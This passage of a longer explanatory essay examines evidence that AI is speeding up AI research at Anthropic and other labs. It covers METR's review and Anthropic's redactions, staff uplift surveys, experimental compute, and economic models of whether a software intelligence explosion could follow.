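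*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning the kind of task. METR considers the link between these scores and broader abilities uncertain, with good reason. In March, its researchers reported in one of METR's *Notes* that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a well-known programming benchmark.

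METR also found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". So if AI has sped up research there, it has done so mainly by helping people.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

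METR writes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also discloses that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Outsiders can examine the AECI scores and dispute the slope, but they can't check METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the change. The forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on that judgement about the cause.

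Anthropic had given its own estimate in August, in a public report on the risks of its models. The company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

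Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure. Cotra explains that the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities are improving twice as fast as at their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

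In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it has already met it. Anthropic had a regulatory reason to report a figure below two in August and a commercial reason to describe its progress as fast in November, so its wording both times is weak evidence. The private estimate is better evidence, and it roughly agrees with METR's, but the two aren't independent because METR used Anthropic's data.

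### From "twice as fast" to 1.7 times

METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI. To work out from this how fast progress would be if only AI had changed, a forecaster has to decide what 80 percent of a doubling means.

One method adds the causes together. A doubling adds 1 to the old pace, and AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, so AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. The other method multiplies the causes. AI then contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, which together give 2. Both methods also work with the measured figure of 1.9 instead of the rounded 2.

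| Overall acceleration | AI's part if causes multiply | AI's part if causes add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.67 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.80 |

Three of the four results round to 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project used. The project could have reached it by multiplying from either starting point or by adding from 1.9, but adding from an exact doubling gives 1.8. The choice hardly affects the forecasts. METR's 80 percent share matters much more, because a share of 50 percent would reduce AI's part of a doubling to between 1.4 and 1.5.

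Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's documentation for one of its Haiku models also gave a figure of about 1.7, but for the overall acceleration on the index, from all causes. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

### What a twelvefold uplift would mean

Ryan Greenblatt's model, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, converts uplift into acceleration (the speed-up in AI progress as a whole) in two steps. In the first, research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. In the second, better methods supply about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs supply the rest.

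If the uplift is 4 and computing power does not change, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Two-thirds of AI progress speeds up by that much and one-third does not change, so progress as a whole is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress in this model requires an uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8, and Cotra gets about 10 because she allows for the easy ideas running out. Anthropic wrote in the spring that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Its staff were reporting an uplift of 4 at the time, which implies about 40, a figure Greenblatt found very hard to believe.

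By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of up to 12x. Greenblatt's formula converts that to nearly triple the pace of AI progress, well above what METR measured. Diminishing returns or exaggerated reports could explain the gap.

The way Anthropic collected these numbers makes them hard to trust. The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which people chose an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Its review of Anthropic's February risk report had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

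The question was unclear too. Greenblatt distinguishes several things that an employee might mean by "four times more productive":

- Serial labour acceleration is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they now are with it. His model needs this number.
- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times more people the company would need. A given multiple is worth much less here.
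- Current work acceleration is how many times longer this week's work would have taken without AI.

The last is the easiest to estimate and can be far larger than the others. Suppose a researcher spends half of each day writing code and half thinking about results. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster and doesn't change the thinking, the same work takes a little over half a day, an uplift of about 1.8. The researcher then fills the spare time with more coding, including charts and side experiments that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Soon most of the week's work would have taken 12 times as long without AI, so the researcher can honestly report a figure of 12.

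Anthropic's code output raises the same difficulty. By the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, nevertheless argued in July that under standard economic assumptions the increase implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. In the spring, Greenblatt had estimated the company-wide uplift at about 1.55.

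### What researchers would give up for better AI

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI rather than GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. This is a better question than asking them for a multiple. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power or 40 percent of its headcount. He converts both answers into an uplift of about 1.3.

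His figures follow from Greenblatt's exponents and one further assumption, that a team's useful labour grows with the square root of its size. A team that gives up 40 percent of its people keeps about 77 percent of its useful labour, so the remaining people have to work about 1.29 times as fast to make up the difference. A team that gives up 30 percent of its computing power slows to 0.7^0.45, or about 85 percent, of its old research speed, and its people have to work about 1.34 times as fast to restore it. The two answers nearly agree, which is mildly reassuring about the assumptions.

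The same arithmetic shows how extreme the Anthropic reports are. Tadepalli used an uplift of 7 in his earlier explainer, but later realised this meant Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental compute, to losing its best AI. He suspects that the staff would disagree if someone put it to them that way. With an uplift of 12, the company should be willing to give up more than 99 percent of its researchers to keep its best AI. Tadepalli also doubts that people who report being "12 times" as productive would say they were 1,100 percent more productive, though the two mean the same thing.

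His conversion is sensitive to the exponents. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing power somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. With those values, the trade of computing power implies an uplift from about 1.2 to 2.3. The estimate based on headcount doesn't depend on the exponents, but it rises from 1.3 to 1.7 if each additional researcher contributes as much as the one before. All of these figures are closer to Greenblatt's spring estimate than to 12.

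A more serious objection is that OpenAI's researchers were choosing between new AI and slightly older AI. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so their total uplift is larger than 1.3. If GPT-5.2 alone made them 1.5 times as fast, the total would be about 2. But this comparison is nearly the right one for judging METR's result. METR measured acceleration relative to a period that ended in October 2025, only two months before GPT-5.2 came out, so most of the help researchers got from models of that generation belongs in the baseline.

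Still, the survey comes from a different company, and its question was hypothetical. Researchers in AI laboratories compete for scarce computing power, so they may refuse out of habit to give up more than 30 percent of theirs. Anthropic's internal models may also be better at research than OpenAI's were.

An uplift of 1.3 would speed up AI progress by only about 10 to 12 percent. Tadepalli expects the true effect at Anthropic to be slightly larger.

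### What happened when METR timed programmers

METR's trials of software developers show why it distrusts self-reports. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. They took about 20 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent.

The developers thought they were working faster than normal when they were working more slowly. They put their speed at 1.25 times normal, but it was about 0.83 times, so they overestimated it by a factor of 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's uplift figure of 12 to 8, which is still very large. The trial is therefore not enough by itself to discredit the October polls, and the tools have improved greatly since. But it does show that feeling faster is unreliable evidence of how much faster someone is working.

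METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but by February 2026 the method no longer gave reliable results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably say how long each task had taken.

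People's refusal to work without AI is weak evidence that it helps, since they may simply find work more pleasant with it. But their refusal makes AI's effect much harder to measure. The problem is worse at Anthropic because its researchers use Claude all day and no comparable group works without it.

### More computing power for experiments

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Cotra's estimate of how much AI must have helped researchers to produce a doubling also assumes that compute kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic has been running far more experiments than the old trend would predict, much less help from AI would explain the same result.

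In Greenblatt's model, having twice as much experimental compute as the old trend makes research 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast and overall AI progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no uplift. For AI progress to be 1.9 times as fast, as METR measured, researchers need an uplift of about 4.7 if experimental compute stays on trend, about 2.7 if it is twice the trend, and about 1.9 if it is three times the trend. An uplift of 2 or 3 is much easier to reconcile with OpenAI's survey than one of 5 or 10.

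Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic has done this, because anything that makes researchers more productive also makes each chip they use more valuable. A researcher who now has three ideas a week worth testing, instead of one, can use three times as many experiments. He writes that it would be "crazy" for Anthropic to see its researchers speed up drastically and not give them more chips.

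Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes this further and reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than 50. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If experimental compute grows exactly in step with uplift, labour accounts for 55 percent of the extra research speed under Greenblatt's exponents, which lowers METR's 80 percent to 44. If the causes multiply, AI would then contribute a factor of about 1.36 to a doubling, instead of 1.74.

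Tadepalli's argument is good, but it relies on Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for what the company did. METR saw internal data on computing power and still settled on 80 percent. Anthropic may also have been unable to buy or free up the chips. Todd reported in the spring that the price of computing power, which usually falls by about 30 percent a year, had risen by 30 percent in four months. A company whose customers are competing for its chips cannot easily double what it gives to researchers. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much its experimental compute has grown since October 2025.

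Part of the disagreement is about what to count as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably count the result as an effect of AI. But forecasters who expect AI to keep speeding up its own development need to separate the effect of faster researchers from the effect of more chips, because a company can copy an AI researcher in seconds but has to wait for more chips. Tadepalli also argues that if experiments matter this much, governments could slow the process by restricting the computing power companies use for them.

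### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress requires neither extra chips nor much help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI went through a very similar change a year earlier. Its models' scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their scores sped up by about the same amount.

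Each company seems to have doubled its speed only once, whereas a second doubling from coding agents would have brought the frontier to about four times its original pace. On this account, Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI also considers the likely cause of the earlier acceleration, but Anthropic got the gain later. This would also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, since some of their speed-up came before October 2025.

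METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and it applies its 80 percent to the current pace. Staff surveys support the view that other causes contributed. In February 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported a median uplift of 2, which Greenblatt's formula converts to an acceleration of only about 1.3. Even if their estimates were accurate, AI could not have caused most of a near-doubling that winter.

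This makes METR's 80 percent puzzling. METR describes the whole period since October 2025 with a single faster rate. If AI contributed little at the start of that period and a lot by the end, the other causes must have shrunk about as fast as AI's contribution grew, or the pace would have kept rising. That could have happened if, for example, companies used up the quick gains from reinforcement learning just as agents became good enough to help. The timing is also harder to judge because faster research takes a while to produce a better model. But it would be a convenient coincidence for the two changes to offset each other, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that might make it believable.

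The scores also fit a one-off jump combined with a faster trend. Todd estimated that Mythos, the model Anthropic introduced in the spring, made about six months of progress on the company's index in two months. He suspected an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one, matched the data quite well. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump can explain the whole change if only public models are counted, but he thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule that out. His objection doesn't apply to dprkay's version, which also includes a faster trend, but that version leaves less acceleration for AI to explain.

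### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

If AI is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, other companies with similar agents should be seeing something comparable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. The company warned that overall progress "likely won't keep pace" with those increases, because research has many potential bottlenecks. It also said that people still choose the priorities and judge the results.

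A second OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* but subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives its main results. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs. They finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

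These figures don't necessarily contradict the claim about a research intern in September, because an intern works under direction. A researcher who can spot a mistake after twenty minutes and restart the agent will get good work out of a system that fails half the time on its own. The researcher works faster but is still necessary, and spends much of the day supervising. This is consistent with a useful uplift, but hard to reconcile with an uplift of 12.

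The Google DeepMind results that Tadepalli likened to OpenAI's come from the safety report for Gemini 4. They are weaker evidence against METR than they seem, because the figures for the different companies measure different things. METR tracked how fast Anthropic's models improve, while Udinmwen's figures for OpenAI show how often agents finish a task. A company's models could improve twice as fast even if its agents fail at half their tasks, as long as the successes are valuable and someone discards the failures.

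Anthropic may also be ahead of the other two. But the AI Futures Project based its 2027 forecast largely on Anthropic's data, and OpenAI, which can see its own internal models, has set a later target. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

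## Whether faster research keeps making itself faster

If OpenAI meets its target, or Anthropic reaches it sooner, a company will have automated researchers that it can copy. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would be certain.

Good's argument leaves out diminishing returns. A company can remove the duplicated text from its training data only once, and the next improvement is usually harder to find. The fourth premise of the three-year case is that the speed-up continues despite diminishing returns, and a small model shows how much the case depends on this premise.

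### A model with one parameter

Let S stand for the level of AI software, measured by how much research a company gets out of a fixed set of chips. When S doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many automated researchers. Let R stand for all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The simplest relation between them is

S = R^r

where r is the return to research. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles S. If r is 2, it quadruples S, and if r is 0.5, it raises S by only about 41 percent.

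To double S, the company has to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But once AI does all the research, the rate of effort is proportional to S, so it doubles each time S does. Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | The tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
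|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | About 3 weeks | About 26 months |
| 1 | The same time | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 7 years | About 27 years |

Ten doublings make S about a thousand times as high. If the return, r, is 1.5, they happen on roughly the San Francisco timetable. If r is 1, they take five years from the automation of research, which fits a forecast of superintelligence in six or seven years. If r is 0.7, they take decades. Changing r alone can therefore produce all three positions. They would be hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling takes a little under five months if r is 1.5 and about eight months if r is 0.7.

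The model puts no limit on computing power for experiments and assumes that AI already does all the research. It also leaves out the effort that researchers waste by trying the same things at the same time. Such duplication makes successive doublings speed up or slow down more gradually, but leaves the threshold at 1.

S is also a measure of quantity. A thousandfold rise in S gives a company a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability, which is not superintelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this growth in numbers a "labour explosion". It treats models of this kind as something like a lower bound, because a company could also have its researchers work on making AI more intelligent.

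### Estimates of r

Economists can estimate r from years when people still did nearly all the research. If software efficiency and total research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For instance, r is 1 if both double in the same time.

Several teams have tried this. Erdil and two colleagues studied computer chess, Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied both vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli (2026) collects their results and adds his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

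| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all but one of the ranges extend below 1. Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in such numbers, including their own. A count of research papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from another, and a count of a company's staff misses what the company learns from universities. They think experiments would settle more than further analysis of the historical data.

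The growth of efficiency is just as uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how fast better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result. The estimates run from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training in small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, the lowest figure implies an r of about 0.4 and the highest an r of about 2.1. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, but nobody knows which measure best predicts the productivity of automated researchers.

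Tadepalli argues that the computing power needed to run a finished model matters most, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. He relies mainly on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After he removes the effect of cheaper hardware, the computing power needed falls about 3.2-fold a year. He averages this with estimates from training and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown slightly more slowly, at about 2.4-fold a year, so his estimate of r is just above 1.

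In the simple model, if the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about four years at Tadepalli's central figure. They take 17 months at the top of his range and about 1,800 years at the bottom, which in practice means the process stalls.

### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli's larger objection to the simple model is that it lets quantity replace quality without limit. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students, working together, would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, so he separates progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (how much work it does per chip on those tasks).

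He finds that an explosion needs both efficiency and capability to rise, because the slower of the two limits the overall pace. If only efficiency rises, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the research still has to wait for people to do theirs. If only capability rises, AI can do more kinds of task, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over all of them.

He estimates the return on capability by combining METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test set. On his central assumptions, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. That gives a return of 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He also draws 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, and 49 percent produce an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of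 an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency is the slower kind of progress in 80 percent of the draws.

The figure for capability looks too high. Between GPT-5 and the best models of November 2026, the horizon rose from a little over two hours to about a working week, which is roughly four doublings. If each doubling let AI do 60 percent of the remaining research work, AI should have become able to do about 98 percent of the work that was beyond GPT-5. That is hard to believe when Claude was leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August. The error probably comes from his assumption that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. AI may learn to do much longer tasks while still failing at some short ones that need good judgement.

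His conclusion could hold even if the return on capability were a third of his estimate, because it would still exceed 1. The rate of efficiency progress matters more. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. AI companies know much more about this rate than outsiders do, so they could narrow the uncertainty by publishing it.

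### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

The simple model assumes that software twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, but it supplies less than that while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, work out how large the shortfall is now.

They multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1. The second is how much models improve when algorithms do. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about four and a half points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much each extra point adds to the company's research effort. Progress keeps speeding itself up if the product is greater than 1, which requires each point to increase research effort by at least 15 percent. At that rate, four and a half points roughly double the research effort, as the simple model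 assumes.

For a rough estimate, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers a negligible boost at the start and a fourfold boost by 2026, based on what Anthropic's staff reported. That works out to about 9 percent per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and each round of progress would bring a smaller boost than the last.

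Even 9 percent is probably too high, because the staff were almost certainly overestimating. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour also lowers it to about 5 percent.

But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI agents went from novelties to everyday tools, so the latest points may have added much more than the first. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of up to 12 in October. If uplift really tripled from 4, Greenblatt's formula implies about 1.8 times the research effort. That would pass the 15 percent test if the models gained no more than about four points over the same period. The emoji polls behind the October figure are too weak to show that the threshold has been passed, but they are a good reason not to rely on a calculation that uses numbers from the spring.

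The estimated return of 1 is also out of date, because it comes from the years before coding agents, when research effort roughly tripled each year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown much faster since then and efficiency has not, the return has fallen.

A July note from two of the paper's authors, published by METR (2026), calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

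Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could start and then fade. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI learns to do one of them with a hundredth of the computing power. The total needed falls by just under half. Progress looks spectacular while this is happening, but afterwards nearly all the computing power goes to the step that AI has not improved. Some steps also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a piece of code already gets 50 percent of the possible performance from a chip, researchers can at most double its performance.

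*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to a tree from which agents can pick the apples up to a certain height. Agents can cheaply try thousands of ways to prompt a model or to improve the software around it. Improving the first and largest stage of training is much harder, because testing whether a change works at scale takes a long time and a lot of money. For agents to keep progress going without people, each generation has to improve the next by more than the previous generation improved it. Picking the low apples faster achieves this only if it also helps the agents reach higher.

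### Whether experiments will hold the researchers back

Most of these estimates provide little evidence about Erdil's objection that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Adding a million AI researchers would not increase the supply of chips, so if researchers are a poor substitute for experiments, most of the million would contribute little.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is roughly the percentage by which a company shifts its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits output. At zero, the company needs them in a fixed proportion, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars.

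Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ in two ways from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated computing power itself as the input, σ was 2.58, so a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power would lead a company to use about 28 percent more computing power per researcher. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. Their model rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

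The two answers conflict because computing power got much cheaper relative to researchers, but the largest models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. The companies spent a rising share of their budgets on computing power. If they were buying raw computing power, they were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if it could replace researchers. But if they were buying large experiments, they were spending more on them even though the price of each was rising faster than wages, as they would if they could not manage without them.

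Both estimates have serious problems. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The estimate based on large experiments is weaker still, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in this ratio would not affect σ, but if the ratio is this uncertain for one company in one year, there is little reason to think it was the same for four companies over a decade. The 27 yearly observations are also too few to settle the matter.

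If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is the same as in the simple model, that r is above 1. If σ is below 1 and experimental compute is fixed, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next one so much easier that human researchers could have set it off without AI. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible.

Greenblatt's and Cotra's formulas both set σ at exactly 1, an assumption less favourable to an explosion than it looks. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling labour while computing power stays fixed produces only about 1.46 times as much research. Each doubling of S then takes less time than the last only if r is above about 1.8. Of the central estimates of r, only Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models is high enough.

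### Davidson's reply

Davidson discusses the objection at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts by showing that when σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits how fast research can go, even with infinitely many perfect researchers. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the current speed.

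| σ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

Epoch AI pointed out that σ is about 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. The same value in AI research would cap the speed-up at about sixfold, and diminishing returns would then slow progress.

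Davidson finds a cap that low hard to believe. Unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop the failures early, learn more from small models and improve every part of the training process. He considers a cap below 10 implausible and leans towards one above 30. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model first, so he sees little reason to use its σ for AI research. The factory estimates also come from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure only the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers would get smarter and think faster too.

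These are good reasons to distrust the factory numbers, but they don't show that σ is higher in AI research. He bases his belief about the maximum on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers who, like him, have never worked with unlimited brilliant colleagues.

His best argument is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so σ no longer matters, and the threshold for r goes back to 1.

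A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't provide more of them. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run fell considerably over the previous ten years, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same years and could have made up for part of the shortage.

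Cunningham and colleagues raise a related problem, drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and others. Many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, the size of the training run limits how much better algorithms can help, and progress stops at that limit until the company has more chips. Every historical estimate of r comes from a period when training runs were growing four- or fivefold a year, so r could be lower in an explosion with a fixed supply of chips. But perhaps researchers found algorithms suited to large models because companies were building large models and had no reason to look for other algorithms.

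Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computing power would hardly affect the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. Although Davidson wrote the best-known defence of the idea of a software intelligence explosion, he did not say it would probably happen. In spring 2025 he put the chance at 10 to 40 percent, defining the explosion as software alone making training at least 100,000 times more effective in under a year. Erdil's 10 to 20 percent chance of a software-only singularity within three years refers to a less extreme event over a fixed period, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

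### How long one turn of the loop takes

With r at 1.5, the doublings in the simple model get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 29 months. Nobody expects this to happen literally. Forethought's 2026 paper shows that this result comes from treating improvement as continuous, when an AI has to finish improving its successor before the successor can begin work.

Forethought calls the length of one such turn the generation time. In a version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. The growth is explosive because the turns keep shrinking towards zero. If no turn can take less than a week, or even a second, only a finite number fit into any period, and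 each makes only a finite improvement.

The time each round of improvement takes varies widely. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it soon runs out of improvements if the model itself stays the same. A better method for the main stage of training takes months to produce results, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Forethought thinks it very unlikely that any company could cut the time for the whole process to near zero.

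It predicts that growth will pass through several phases instead. Progress starts at the pace set by human researchers and accelerates as AI takes over and the turns get shorter. Once the turns are as short as they can be, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, then levels off as the software approaches some limit.

A minimum length for each turn might make little difference to the forecasts. Suppose r is 1.5, each doubling of S takes one turn, and no turn can be shorter than three months. The first three doublings take as long as before, and each later one takes three months. Ten doublings then take about three years instead of 26 months. With a minimum of one month, the delay is only a few days. Either minimum prevents infinite growth, but the company still has software a thousand times as good within about three years. Forethought points out that even if AI made research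 ten times as fast and the speed never increased again, a year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

The paper also warns against reading too much into measurements of the loop. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would be alarming, but it would not show whether the acceleration would last. For the same reason, a result such as Cunningham and colleagues' 9 percent can't rule out a later explosion. Forethought suggests that governments could require AI companies to report how long each turn of the loop takes, particularly for the main stage of training and for reinforcement learning.

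## Whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything

In that model, a company whose software had doubled ten times would have an enormous supply of AI researchers. Superintelligence also has to beat the best lawyers, biologists and managers at their own work. The fifth premise of the three-year case is that an AI that excelled at AI research would soon do this too. Patel, for instance, expects AI to become as broadly capable as people within a year of a model that excels at AI research, and then to overtake them quickly.

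The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything. Lifland and colleagues describe top-expert-dominating AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, but Tadepalli points out that the project's model treats it as one more milestone in AI research. Any sign that AI research is speeding up therefore moves the model's date for superintelligence earlier.

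People with longer forecasts usually reject this link. They think the last step depends on things outside the laboratory, such as data from other fields, which a company cannot get just by having better researchers. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research at Anthropic, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about what comes afterwards. Tadepalli finds their objection plausible but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to join the debate.

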